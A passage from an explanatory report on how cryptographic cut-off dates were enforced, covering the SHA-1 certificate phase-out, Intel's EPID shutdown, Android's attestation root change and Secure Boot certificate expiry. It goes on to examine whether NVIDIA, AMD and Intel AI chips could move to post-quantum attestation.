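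Old phones and computers could not read the replacement certificates, which used SHA-2. Cloudflare estimated that 1.69% of browsers in use did not support SHA-2, which could mean over 37 million people. Cloudflare and Facebook proposed a class of "Legacy Verified" certificates that would let authorities continue issuing SHA-1 certificates for these users. Some servers could already detect what a visitor's device supported and send a suitable certificate, so a website would not have had to use SHA-1 for everyone.

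If any certificate authority kept issuing SHA-1 certificates, a forger could have it sign a certificate whose hash matched that of a forged one. The forged certificate would then work against every browser that still accepted SHA-1, including modern ones, because the forger chooses which certificate to present. *What Will Happen With SHA-1 and Browser Users on January 1st, 2016?* (2015), an article by the PKI Consortium, a group of certificate authorities, reported that the proposal seemed to have no support from browser or operating-system makers. It added that most of the affected people were already having trouble, since 84% of the largest sites had moved to SHA-2. Windows XP users could install Firefox, which supported SHA-2 on XP.

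Payment companies did get waivers. Some card terminals relied on the same public authorities as websites but could not check SHA-2 signatures, and replacing or updating them took longer than installing a new certificate on a server. In early 2016 Mozilla agreed to let Symantec issue a few more SHA-1 certificates to the payment processor Worldpay. The terms proposed for Symantec's exception included:

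- publishing every certificate in a public log and announcing it to the CA/Browser Forum
- having an auditor confirm that Symantec had issued no other SHA-1 certificates
- reporting the certificates as revoked whenever Firefox checked them, so that terminals could use them but Firefox would not

These terms limited the harm more than a general extension would have. Outsiders could count the exceptions, and the revocation rule protected the browser's users from certificates meant only for terminals. The terminals remained exposed to collision attacks on SHA-1.

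Some authorities also issued SHA-1 certificates without permission. On 31 January 2016, *More SHA-1 certs* (Bowen, 2016) listed four from the previous week, issued by subordinate authorities under SHECA, DigiCert and Symantec. Mozilla, in a draft record, counted five that Symantec issued after the deadline. Outsiders could find these violations because the certificates showed their real dates.

### WoSign's backdated certificates

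WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, voted for the issuance cut-off in 2014, but in 2016 it issued SHA-1 certificates backdated to before the deadline. Browsers treated these as old certificates, which they would accept until 2017. Sleevi had warned about this trick when Entrust argued that an issuance cut-off would be enough.

Investigators exposed the backdating with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can look up certificates. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp. A certificate dated December 2015 that first appears in the logs months later is suspicious, but this is not conclusive because authorities did not yet have to log everything. The evidence is stronger if the authority put the log's timestamp inside the certificate before signing it, because a certificate that contains a 2016 timestamp cannot have existed in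 2015.

The PKI Consortium's *2017*, the certificate authorities' review of the year, says that Mozilla used these logs to identify problems with WoSign's certificates. Mozilla also learned that WoSign had bought another authority, StartCom, without telling browser makers. It stopped trusting new certificates from both companies, and Apple and Google made similar decisions. Websites could keep using older certificates from the two companies at first, so the decisions initially hurt mainly the companies' future sales.

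WoSign's certificates were worthless unless browsers accepted them, so rejecting its future certificates was a far more serious punishment than a fine. But the punishment came months after WoSign had broken the rule, and it depended on someone noticing. Google also announced that from October 2017 Chrome would reject new certificates that were missing from the logs, which would make backdating much harder to hide.

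### Removal and the public collision

Browser makers tightened their warnings in 2016. In April, Microsoft's *An update to our SHA-1 deprecation roadmap* (2016) said its browsers would remove the lock icon from sites with SHA-1 certificates that summer. Apple later hid the green padlock for such sites in macOS Sierra.

Chrome began its final removal of SHA-1 support with version 56 at the end of January 2017, a few weeks after the 1 January deadline that Google had set for ending all support in *An update on SHA-1 certificates in Chrome* (2015). Whalley explained in *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome* (2016) that the change would pass through Chrome's test versions and reach ordinary users with the normal release, rather than take effect on a fixed date.

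Mozilla was more careful after its reversal a year earlier. In *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016), it announced that Firefox 51 would begin rejecting SHA-1 certificates for a small sample of users, which it would expand as it gained confidence. In December 2016 it first tested whether the ban could again block Firefox's own updates. An add-on connected to a Mozilla website from users' computers and compared the certificate it received with the real one. About 2.8 million checks found the expected root certificate, and only a few dozen found a certificate for the wrong site. Mozilla concluded that it could ban SHA-1 certificates from public authorities without cutting users off from updates.

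The ban did not apply to private authorities, which companies run for their own networks. An employee's computer trusts such an authority because the company has installed its root certificate. Firefox kept accepting SHA-1 certificates from these roots by default, which also avoided most of the trouble with antivirus products, and Microsoft exempted them too. Google accepted them only until Chrome 57 in March 2017, unless a company's administrator turned on a policy to allow them. It planned to remove that policy in the first release after 1 January 2019, but Whalley warned that Google might do so sooner if SHA-1 were seriously broken.

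This exemption was safer than continued public issuance. A private authority's certificates work only on computers where someone has installed its root, so a forgery would endanger the company that had accepted the risk and not the whole web. Some operators of old equipment moved from public to private certificates to use the exemption, although they had to install the root on every device themselves.

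On 23 February 2017, researchers from the Dutch institute CWI and Google published the first practical SHA-1 collision. *SHA-1 is broken* (Böck, 2017) describes it as two files with the same hash. The collision ended any argument that attacks on SHA-1 were only theoretical, although it was of a simpler kind that would not have been enough to forge a certificate by the method described above.

Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017) appeared the same day and said that the ban would reach all Firefox users the next day. Chrome 56 had been available for about four weeks. Public certificate authorities had been barred from issuing SHA-1 certificates for almost fourteen months, so even users of browsers that still accepted them had some protection.

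Microsoft's browsers were in this position for another 75 days. The company had been the first to set a date for rejecting SHA-1 certificates, 1 January 2017, but it was the last of these three to enforce one. In 2016 SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Pushes Ahead With SHA-1 Deprecation* reported a new date of February 2017, and InfoQ's *Google, Microsoft, and Mozilla Urge Site Operators to Replace SHA–1 Certificates* gave it as 14 February. An April 2017 addition to Microsoft's *SHA-1 deprecation countdown* (2016) announced a date of 9 May, and Microsoft (2017) confirmed that its browsers began blocking the certificates that day.

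Microsoft also narrowed its original plan, which was to retire SHA-1 for software signing a year before websites. Microsoft's *Windows Enforcement of SHA1 Certificates* lists software-signing certificates as unaffected by the May 2017 change and says the company adjusted its plan after talking to others in the industry. Many older Windows computers had trouble with SHA-2 software signatures, as developers complained in comments on the 2013 announcement, so websites turned out to be easier to switch.

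A few SHA-1 signatures remained in less visible places for much longer. In January 2026, Dickson (2026) noted in *Voting Period Begins* that some subordinate authorities still had unexpired certificates signed with SHA-1, and some authorities still signed lists of revoked certificates with it. His ballot required authorities to revoke those certificates and stop signing new lists with SHA-1 by a final deadline of 15 September 2026, more than ten years after the first issuance cut-off. All 26 certificate issuers that voted approved the ballot, according to Zacharopoulos (2026) in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC097*.

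### How much SHA-1 was left

Published figures for SHA-1 use differ widely, even for the same month, in large part because the sources counted different things. In late 2016 the security company Venafi said that 35% of 11 million public websites still used SHA-1, according to InfoQ, while AffirmTrust's *SHA-1 Deprecation 2017* put the figure at 2.5% of certificates found online. Mozilla's figure for October was 0.8%.

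| Date | SHA-1's share | What the figure measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | about 14% | certificates in Google's logs that used SHA-1 and stayed valid past the start of 2016, including revoked ones | Sleevi |
| May 2015 | falls below SHA-2's | certificates in Netcraft's survey of websites | Netcraft |
| December 2015 | up to 15.9% | sites without SHA-2 support among the top 200,000, from SSL Pulse | PKI Consortium |
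| May 2016 | 3.5% | use of SHA-1 on the web, measured by Firefox | Mozilla |
| October 2016 | 0.8% | the same measure | Mozilla |
| November 2016 | 2.5% | certificates found online, with no method given | AffirmTrust |
| Late 2016 | 35% | 11 million public websites, studied by Venafi | InfoQ |
| January 2017 | 1.0% | over 13 million certificates in Netcraft's survey | PKI Consortium |
| Early 2017 | 0.09% | connections made by Firefox 50 | Mozilla |

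Firefox's figures are based on the sites its users visited, so a popular site counts far more than an abandoned one. Popular sites generally switched first, which makes these figures lower than a count of certificates or websites. Venafi also found that the most popular sites had done well at switching. But Venafi's 35% is hard to reconcile with Netcraft's 1.0% a couple of months later. Venafi may have included certificates that browsers did not trust, such as those that devices sign for themselves, but InfoQ does not explain the method.

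A low share can still represent many machines. Netcraft's 1.0% was about 130,000 certificates. Internet scans cited by Mozilla in early 2017 found about 300,000 hosts with SHA-1 certificates from public authorities. One certificate can serve several hosts, which could explain the higher number. About 11% of these hosts had already-revoked certificates, and many of the rest were payment processors' internal systems that no browser visited.

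The share of connections is the most useful of these measures for a browser maker because it predicts how many error pages users will see. At 0.09%, about one connection in 1,100 would fail. The figure would have been of little use to a payment company whose terminals never appeared in browser statistics.

It is unclear from these figures how much of the decline the deadlines caused. The steepest recorded fall, from 3.5% to 0.8% in five months of 2016, came when authorities could no longer renew SHA-1 certificates and browsers were close to rejecting them. Both would have pushed operators to switch. But Netcraft attributed part of the earlier growth in SHA-2 to the Heartbleed bug. Around half a million certificates had to be replaced after Heartbleed, and many authorities were already using SHA-256 for new ones.

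### Why the deadline held

Very few companies controlled the software that verified certificates. Once Google, Microsoft and Mozilla had settled on similar dates, a certificate authority could not keep its customers by continuing to offer SHA-1 certificates, because these would soon stop working in most browsers. This removed the competitive pressure that had made the 2011 recommendation ineffective. The issuers were also fairly concentrated. Sleevi found that about a dozen organisations had issued 92% of the SHA-1 certificates that would remain valid past the start of 2016.

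Automatic updates let those companies enforce the deadline without persuading each user to act. They also let browser makers introduce the ban gradually and measure how much it broke. Mozilla could test its final ban by sending a small add-on to a sample of users, and could withdraw the change if too many websites failed. The January 2016 reversal was harder only because the change had blocked the updates themselves.

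Website operators could switch to SHA-256, which was well over a decade old and worked in current browsers. Respected certificate authorities would usually replace a SHA-1 certificate for free, and operators could keep their existing server hardware and, in most cases, their software.

Most SHA-1 certificates would also have expired within a few years even without a ban, and after the issuance cut-off operators could renew only with SHA-2. Chrome's early warnings addressed the exceptions that lasted longer, such as a certificate that the accounting firm Deloitte obtained in February 2015 and that was valid until 2020. By the time browsers rejected SHA-1, most SHA-1 certificates had already expired and been replaced.

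Systems without these advantages caused most of the trouble. Old phones no longer received updates, some payment terminals could not read the replacement, and security products that intercepted traffic kept creating new SHA-1 certificates after public certificate authorities had been told to stop. Browser makers could enforce the date for almost all web traffic, but they still needed waivers and exemptions for equipment that people would have had to update or replace by hand.

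## Has a hardware attestation ever been switched off on a date?

Intel switched off one kind of attestation from its processors on 2 April 2025 by closing the service that checked it, and some older processors had no other way to attest. Google and Microsoft have replaced keys or certificates that hardware relies on, but without shutting out old devices. Google moved newer Android phones to a new attestation root key between February and April 2026 and let older phones keep the old one. Microsoft's 2011 certificates for checking a PC's start-up software expired between June and October 2026, but PCs that still depend on them continue to start.

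None of these companies acted because someone had broken the old cryptography, and all three replacements still rely on RSA or elliptic curves. The cases are useful because the devices shipped with keys or certificates already installed and some could not accept new ones, whereas most website operators in the SHA-1 case only had to install a new file.

### Intel's closure of EPID attestation

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in an enclave, a protected region of memory that other software on the machine cannot read. Before sending an enclave a password or encryption key, a remote service can ask for an attestation showing which program the enclave contains.

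The older attestation method used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a group signature scheme. Each processor in a group has its own private key, but a verifier checks all the group's signatures with one public key. The verifier therefore learns that a genuine Intel processor signed the attestation, but not which one. The remote service forwarded the attestation to Intel, which verified the signature, checked for revoked keys and returned a signed verdict.

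In the newer method, which uses ECDSA, Intel certifies the processor's keys and customers can check the certificate chain on their own servers. Intel said in 2022 that data-centre customers had moved to this method because it gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. By 2025 many of the products that used EPID were no longer supported, and Intel chose to focus on newer ones.

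Intel's *End of Life Announcement* set the service's closure for 2 April 2025. Intel limited access to the test environment six months earlier, on 29 September 2024, so developers were affected before live systems were. The blockchain project Secret Network was already preparing for the closure in May 2024, so operators had at least ten months' notice. Intel kept to the date and shut down every version of the service at once.

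The effect depended on the processor:

- Xeon Scalable server processors from the third generation onwards lost nothing, because they had never supported EPID.
- Older processors with a feature called flexible launch control could switch to ECDSA if the services that checked them switched too. This feature lets a machine's owner, and not only Intel, decide which enclaves may start.
- Older processors without that feature lost Intel's remote attestation altogether, since Intel made it a requirement for ECDSA. They could still compute and run enclaves, but a remote service could not get a new verdict on them.

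The third group is the closest precedent for an AI chip whose attestations are no longer recognised. It consisted of consumer processors and small-server Xeons, which were never the main hardware of large data centres. That probably made the closure easier for Intel's customers to accept.

Some consumer uses of SGX ended instead because Intel removed it from its 11th-generation consumer processors. One is playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a Windows PC, which requires SGX. *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies*, a support article by the software company CyberLink, advises people with older PCs to keep them and to check that an update preserves SGX before installing it. Owners may therefore avoid updates to keep an old feature working.

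### What one operator did

Secret Network's computers, or nodes, process encrypted data inside SGX enclaves, and each node has to attest before it can join. The network planned to move to ECDSA attestation on 21 May 2024, more than ten months before Intel's deadline. Operators would have needed to migrate anyway, but the change also let them use newer Xeon processors.

In late 2025, Secret Network's *Upcoming Network Upgrades* gave operators about 60 days' notice that the network would ban Intel's Xeon E-2100 and E-2200 series and anything older. The first software upgrade, in early November, would detect these machines and notify their operators. The second, in early December, would block them. To stay on the network, operators had to switch to newer machines and get the machines' identifiers onto an approved list.

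Secret Network explained that the software identifies a processor's model from a code in the attestation itself, so an operator could not just declare a newer model. Secret Network's *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.25* describes a later release that partly restored access by letting operators run a node on hardware without SGX if they paired it with an existing SGX node. This option was still in beta.

Some of the banned machines were still running nodes months after Intel closed the EPID service. They may have switched to ECDSA, or they may have joined before the closure and never had to attest again. If a verifier checks chips only when they join, a cut-off date would keep out new applicants with old chips but would not remove old chips already admitted. To apply the cut-off to those as well, the verifier would have to require a new attestation from every chip after the date.

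### Intel dates that moved

Intel has been less firm about related deadlines. In 2022 it planned to use EPID attestation to identify processors that lacked certain security updates. It then postponed this, citing feedback from partners and faults in some products, and aimed to start by 18 April 2023.

Intel also twice delayed the end of two old versions of the interface that supplies certificates for ECDSA attestation. The first deadline was 31 October 2025. Intel extended it to 30 April 2026 in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, a notice by forum moderator Scott_R_Intel, and a second notice by Scott_R_Intel moved it to 13 May. Intel delayed the deadline by more than six months in total, even though customers needed to change only their software to move to version 4.

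### Android's new root key

An Android phone can attest that a cryptographic key is in its secure hardware and report whether the phone started with approved software. The attestation comes with a certificate chain that ends in a Google root key. Many parties check these chains, including app developers, identity services and companies that manage employees' phones.

Manufacturers originally put attestation private keys into phones at the factory. If someone leaked one of these keys, Google had to revoke its certificate, and the owners of affected phones could lose access to services that required attestation. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, described a replacement called remote key provisioning:

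1. Each phone generates a permanent key pair in its secure hardware, and the private key never leaves.
2. The manufacturer reads out the public key at the factory and uploads it to Google.
3. When the phone first goes online, it generates separate attestation keys and asks Google to certify them, signing the request with its permanent key.
4. Google checks that signature against the uploaded public key and returns certificates that generally last up to two months.
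5. The phone repeats the request when its certificates expire or it runs out of keys.

Google can therefore move these phones to another root by signing their next certificates under it, and the owners don't have to do anything. The uploaded public keys also give Google a registry of genuine devices.

In March 2022, Bires announced that the root would "eventually" change from RSA to ECDSA, but gave no date. Google created the new root certificate, which uses P-384, on 17 July 2025. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* told verifiers to add it by January 2026. The new root would begin signing on 1 February, and phones with remote provisioning would use it exclusively by 10 April. Verifiers had almost four years' notice that the root would change, but less than seven months to install the new one before its first use.

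The two 2026 dates are 68 days apart, slightly longer than a phone's certificates usually last. Certificates signed under the old root just before the change would therefore have expired by the second date, so Google did not need to revoke them.

The changeover put verifiers at risk more than phone owners. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* confirms that the April switch took place and warns that a verifier without the new root will reject most modern Android phones. That verifier would still accept an old phone. An AI chip manufacturer could cause the same problem by shipping chips with new attestation keys before verifiers have added its new root.

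Phones with factory-installed keys can't switch to the new root, so Google told verifiers to keep trusting the old 4,096-bit RSA root. The old root's current certificate is valid until March 2042, more than six years after NIST's standards will disallow RSA signatures. Google set a date for newer phones to stop using the old root, but no date for verifiers to stop accepting it from the rest.

An earlier certificate for the same RSA key did expire, on 24 May 2026. Google's Pixel 6 phones still use that certificate, according to GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused version of Android. GrapheneOS changed its Auditor app, which verifies phones, to accept expired root certificates until it drops support for the Pixel 6. This did not make forgery easier, because Google still trusted the key itself. But an expiry date works as a cut-off only if verifiers enforce it, and a verifier whose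 users have old devices may decide not to.

Google also took longer than planned to phase out factory keys. Bires expected remote provisioning to become mandatory with Android 13. According to Android Developers, it is optional under the Android 15 policy, and phones launched with Android 16 support only remote provisioning.

Verifiers already have another change to prepare for, because Google plans to add an ML-DSA root. Privacy Guides' *Android 17 is Getting a Post Quantum Cryptography Upgrade* (2026) reported in March that Android 17 would move attestation certificate chains to quantum-resistant algorithms. Google announced the move about two weeks before the P-384 changeover was complete.

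### Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates

Secure Boot protects a PC from malicious software that loads before Windows. The PC's firmware checks the signature on the start-up software and runs it only if the signature leads to a certificate the firmware trusts. The PC checks Microsoft's software but proves nothing to an outsider, so this is not remote attestation. It is still a useful case because Microsoft had to replace certificates stored in the firmware of PCs all over the world.

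Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes a hierarchy of keys, with a platform key at the top that the manufacturer usually owns. Holders of the key-enrolment keys below it can change the firmware's lists of allowed and forbidden signers. Microsoft's 2011 certificates appear both among the enrolment keys and on the list of allowed signers.

Microsoft gives the expiry dates by month. Dell's more exact timetable, which Notebookcheck reproduced, is:

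| 2011 certificate | What it is for | Expired |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | signing changes to the two lists | 24 June 2026 |
| Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA | other companies' start-up software | 27 June 2026 |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | Windows' own start-up software | 19 October 2026 |

The certificates had contained their expiry dates since 2011, but few PC owners would have checked them. Microsoft told administrators about the expiry by early July 2025, almost a year ahead. Its notice, which the German IT company itelio copied, covered all Windows systems released since 2012 except the Copilot+ PCs of 2025.

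Windows Update could install replacement certificates, issued in 2023, on most PCs. Microsoft's *Secure Boot playbook for certificates expiring in 2026* adds that many PCs made since 2024 already had them. Some other machines also needed new firmware from their manufacturers. PCs that Microsoft no longer supported did not get the certificates. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026* says these included Windows 10 machines whose owners had not enrolled in extended security updates.

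On the final expiry date, Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026) reported that most PCs would start as before. At the end of October, WindowsForum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows 10* (2026) also reported that expiry does not stop Windows from starting. PC firmware generally ignores a certificate's expiry date when it checks a signature, so software signed earlier still works.

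PCs without the 2023 certificates will later miss security fixes, because Microsoft needs those certificates for new start-up software, as Maldonado (2026) explained in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*. The expiry therefore resembled an issuance cut-off, limiting what Microsoft could sign in future while PCs continued to accept what it had already signed.

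In January 2026, Microsoft was telling owners to update their Secure Boot certificates "to continue running Windows". On 10 February, its *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) said that a PC without the new certificates would still start and operate normally. The expiry dates had not changed, but an owner who read only the January wording would have expected a much harsher deadline.

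The replacement could also cause failures. Resetting the firmware to a state without the 2023 certificate can prevent a PC from starting, according to Windows Report's *Windows Secure Boot Certificates Expire in 2026, Microsoft Warns of Update Risks*. The owner then has to reapply the certificate from a USB drive.

Another set of Microsoft certificates may have a more immediate effect when it expires on 17 May and 19 June 2027. PCs use these certificates to confirm that they are connecting to genuine Windows Update servers. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027*, published seven months before the first date, warned that administrators would need to take action on some versions of Windows. They will have to do so before the certificates expire, because a PC that can't connect to Windows Update can't download the fix from it. Mozilla had the same problem when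 its SHA-1 ban blocked Firefox's own updates.

### The three cases compared

| | Intel's EPID service | Android's root key | Secure Boot certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | at least 10 months | almost 4 years without a date, then under 7 months with the new root available | almost a year for administrators |
| Who controlled the check | Intel | each app, company or service that verifies phones | the PC's firmware |
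| Update path | switch to ECDSA, if the processor allowed it | automatic for phones with remote provisioning | Windows Update, sometimes with new firmware |
| Devices stranded | older processors without flexible launch control | none, because older phones kept the old root | unsupported PCs, which still start but miss new start-up fixes |

Intel could end acceptance in a day because every EPID check went through its own servers. Google would have needed thousands of independent verifiers to remove the old root, and their doing so would have cut off working phones. NVIDIA is between the two because it could change its own attestation service but not the verifiers that customers run.

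### Owners who want to cheat

In all three cases, the owner generally wanted the check to succeed and the company wanted to help. The operator of a Secret Network node needed a valid attestation to take part, and a phone owner needed one to use certain apps. None of the three companies had to distinguish an obsolete device from one whose owner was hiding something. Under an export-control scheme, however, an AI chip's owner might prefer the check to fail. If old chips no longer had to attest after a cut-off date, an owner could blame the deadline when a chip smuggled abroad stopped attesting.

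The dates also did not test whether a cut-off can stop an owner from forging attestations. Android faces forgery in ordinary use, and Google looks for leaked attestation keys on social media and in the attestations that phones send. It usually revokes them within days, but may take longer if many phones would be affected. These leaks involve the factory-installed keys, which the 2026 changeover left valid, so someone with a leaked key that Google has not yet found can still pretend to have an older phone.

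SGX had a more serious failure in 2025, when researchers published WireTap, an attack that extracted an attestation key by tapping the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Anyone with physical access to such a server, including the operator whom attestation was supposed to constrain, could use the key to forge attestations. Phala, a cloud-computing project that the researchers had named as a possible target, found no sign that anyone had attacked it but announced a move away from SGX.

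Secret Network also had no evidence of an attack, but it replaced the secret from which its nodes derive their encryption keys. It admitted only machines on a list of trusted nodes, so a valid signature was no longer enough to join. The network later planned to accept any machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where Microsoft, not the node's operator, has physical access to the hardware. This would not help a regulator whose target was the cloud company.

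## Can AI chips already in use move to new signatures?

Some chips probably could, but no maker has publicly committed to moving them. According to *Q-Day survival guide* (Savage, 2026), a June 2026 talk by a Red Hat engineer, NVIDIA had published no timeline for post-quantum confidential computing. Newer Android phones could move to another root key because Google can send them new certificates, but an AI chip with an elliptic-curve identity also needs a new key of its own. Its maker can replace the certificates above the chip's own in the chain without changing the hardware, but whether the chip can get a post-quantum key depends mainly on what is in its fuses.

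### What new certificates can repair

A forger who recovers any of NVIDIA's signing keys above the H100's own key in its certificate chain can forge certificates for chips that don't exist. NVIDIA could replace all of those signing keys with ML-DSA keys, then sign a new certificate for each chip's existing elliptic-curve key. It kept every chip's public key, so it could do this without involving the chips. The chips would still supply their old certificates, so verifiers would have to download the new ones. NVIDIA already offers attestation certificates through an online service, Device Identity Services.

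A maker could also publish its registry of device keys under a post-quantum signature. A hash tree with 24 levels can cover about 16.8 million keys, and the maker signs only the hash at the top. Each chip's entry comes with 24 hashes that link its key to the top, so a verifier wouldn't have to store the whole list. With SHA-384, these hashes take 1,152 bytes.

Either method would stop a forger from inventing chips, but neither would protect a real chip whose device key the forger had recovered. The forger would have to recover those keys one at a time. For 10,000 chips, one quantum computer would need almost 14 months at an hour per key, or about 82 years at three days per key. An attack that used one precomputed table for the whole curve would remove most of this delay.

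### A seed or a key in the fuses

Some chips have a secret seed in their fuses and compute their signing keys from it. Suppose a chip computes its elliptic-curve private key as d = H(S, "P-384"), where S is the seed and H is a one-way function. New firmware could compute H(S, "ML-DSA") and use the result as the 32-byte random input from which ML-DSA generates a key pair. A quantum computer can recover d from the chip's public key, but it cannot feasibly run H backwards to find S, so the ML-DSA private key stays secret.

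This fails if the fuses contain d itself. Firmware could still hash d to get an ML-DSA key, but a forger who had recovered d could compute the same key.

A seed also doesn't help if new firmware can't get a suitable secret derived from it. In a careful design, only the hardware or read-only start-up code can use the seed, and it becomes unavailable before replaceable firmware runs. If the start-up code passes a derived secret to the firmware, an update can compute an ML-DSA key from that secret. If it passes on only an elliptic-curve key, the update can't safely derive an ML-DSA key from it, because a quantum attacker could recover the elliptic-curve key and do the same.

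### What each generation could do

Gu and colleagues describe a device identity key stored in the H100's fuses that only one security processor can read. An update might give the H100 an ML-DSA key if its attestation key is derived from a separate fused secret and replaceable firmware receives a value derived from that secret. If the attestation key is derived from the identity key itself, no update can do so safely. NVIDIA has not disclosed which design it used.

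Blackwell chips also have a fused signing key, and the same uncertainty applies. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists attestation as a feature of Rubin, but NVIDIA has not disclosed a post-quantum identity for that generation, and Rubin's networking parts give some reason to doubt that it has one. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the NVLink 6 switch and the ConnectX-9 network adapter, both used in Rubin systems, attest with version 1.1 of SPDM, the standard attestation protocol, which added post-quantum algorithms only in version 1.4. This affects the GPUs too, because NVIDIA (2026) plans to attest the dozens of GPUs, processors and switches in a Vera Rubin rack as a single system, so one part with forgeable signatures would leave a gap in the evidence for the whole rack.

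AMD's server processors look easier to convert. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains that the processors' confidential-computing feature, SEV-SNP, signs attestations with a key that the chip derives from a unique secret and its firmware version numbers. A verifier can send a chip's identifier and those version numbers to AMD's online service and get back a certificate for the matching key. This suggests that AMD holds a secret from which it can compute the key without contacting the chip. If so, AMD could also compute and certify an ML-DSA key for each processor it has sold, as long as new firmware could derive the same key inside the chip.

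AMD would also have to change the format of its attestation reports, because the signature field is too small. It is 512 bytes long in Debian's *abi.go*, a source file from software that reads these reports, and an ML-DSA-87 signature needs about nine times that.

Intel may be in a similar position. In TDX, its feature for confidential virtual machines, an enclave creates the attestation key. A second key certifies it, and Intel signs a certificate for that second key (Intel (2024)). CENSUS found that Intel can derive the certifying keys, so Intel might be able to certify post-quantum replacements for them without contacting each processor. But anyone who stole the secrets Intel uses to derive those keys could forge attestations without a quantum computer.

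Neither company has promised such an upgrade. Intel (2026) says all its new platforms will use post-quantum algorithms throughout by 2030, and Savage reported that a conference keynote gave a 2029 date for all Intel's offerings. Intel has used quantum-resistant signatures to check processor microcode since 2023, starting with PCs and adding servers in 2024. These checks keep forged code out of the processor but don't change how it signs attestations. According to StorageReview, AMD's Venice server processor has a root of trust with post-quantum algorithms, but those too might protect only its firmware.

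| Hardware | Attestation signature | Could an update add a post-quantum key? | Maker's plans for attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | very probably ECDSA on P-384 | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | probably ECDSA | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| NVIDIA Rubin | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| AMD processors with SEV-SNP | ECDSA on P-384 | perhaps, because the key comes from a secret seed | not disclosed |
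| Intel processors with TDX | ECDSA on P-256 | perhaps, because Intel can derive the certifying keys | new platforms by 2030 |
| Google TPUs, AMD Instinct, Intel Gaudi | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Older TPMs | RSA or elliptic curve | not for keys burned in at the factory | depends on the vendor |

Google and AMD helped found Caliptra, a project that designs post-quantum security hardware, but this doesn't show that any particular TPU or Instinct chip contains that hardware. AMD's Helios rack combines 72 Instinct MI455X GPUs with 18 Venice processors, so even if the Venice processors were fully post-quantum, that would cover only part of the rack.

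Savage concluded that all current confidential-computing hardware would need replacing within two to four years. That may be too pessimistic for AMD and Intel processors if the companies choose to use the seeds, but buyers can't count on an upgrade unless the maker commits to one.

### Why chips have to enrol early

NVIDIA says it destroys its copies of the private device keys. Unless it keeps some other secret for each chip, it would have to learn each new public key from the chip itself. Enrolment could work like this:

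1. NVIDIA issues firmware that can derive an ML-DSA key pair and sign with it.
2. The chip sends NVIDIA its new public key and a fresh nonce from NVIDIA, signed with both its old device identity key and the new key.
3. NVIDIA checks the old signature against the public key it recorded at manufacture, and checks that the chip has not already enrolled another key.
4. NVIDIA signs a certificate for the new key, under a post-quantum root.
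5. Verifiers install the new root and start accepting the chip's ML-DSA signatures.

The third step depends on the old signature. Once someone can forge it, they can generate an ML-DSA key on a laptop and enrol it in a real chip's name. NVIDIA would then give the forger a valid post-quantum certificate, which would keep working after verifiers stopped accepting elliptic-curve signatures. If the genuine chip then tried to enrol, NVIDIA would reject it because a key was already registered in its name.

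Enrolment therefore has to close before forgery becomes possible. A chip that spent those years in a warehouse would miss the deadline. Its owner might still be able to enrol it at a site where the maker's staff could connect directly to the hardware, but doing this for thousands of chips would be expensive. AMD and Intel could avoid the deadline if they computed the new keys from secrets they already held, because this wouldn't rely on an old signature.

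The new firmware also has to reach the chip safely. A forger who had broken the RSA key that protects GPU firmware could install a version that enrolled a key the forger chose.

Firmware updates are also a problem because they could change the ML-DSA key. This would happen if the only secret available to the firmware changes with each update, as the H100's attestation key does. NVIDIA would then have to certify the new key, and by that time signatures from the old identity key might be forgeable. To avoid this, a chip would need a lasting post-quantum key that could sign certificates for later keys.

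IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024) describes another mechanism that could serve as a model. AMD can create a signing key and send it to a processor, encrypted under a wrapping key specific to that device. A chip maker could deliver an ML-DSA key in the same way. If the wrapping key were symmetric and already on the chip, a quantum attacker would have no public key from which to recover it.

### Hardware designed for the change

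Caliptra, which Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established in 2022, is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, GPUs and other data-centre chips. At each cold start, the hardware decrypts a seed stored in fuses, derives the next secret from it and clears the decrypted seed. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1, gives the chip both a P-384 elliptic-curve identity key and an ML-DSA-87 one, and the chip's certificates carry signatures of both kinds. A verifier could check the elliptic-curve signatures until a cut-off date and rely on ML-DSA afterwards, with no change to the chip.

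The factory identity is still permanent. An owner can rely on it less by burning fresh random data into two 16-byte slots, which gives the chip a new key for everyday use. The owner registers that key when the chip arrives and should then refuse any other key that the factory identity endorses. The specification warns owners not to rely on the factory identity alone during registration, because an attacker may already have stolen the seed. A maker enrolling post-quantum keys on older chips would need the same precautions against an attacker who had recovered the old key.

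Caliptra 2.0, which introduced ML-DSA, came out in April 2025, according to the roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). The hardware design for version 2.1 followed in October and added ML-KEM. AMD, ASPEED and Axiado have integrated version 1.x, which lacks ML-DSA support. Those products can't simply install version 2.0 firmware, because CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists it as compatible only with version 2.0 hardware and read-only code. No AI chip on sale is known to contain Caliptra 2.x.

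The standards for communicating with such hardware are also recent:

| Standard | Published | Post-quantum support | Example of an implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDM 1.4 | May 2025 | ML-DSA and SLH-DSA signatures, ML-KEM key exchange | PQShield's security software and hardware designs |
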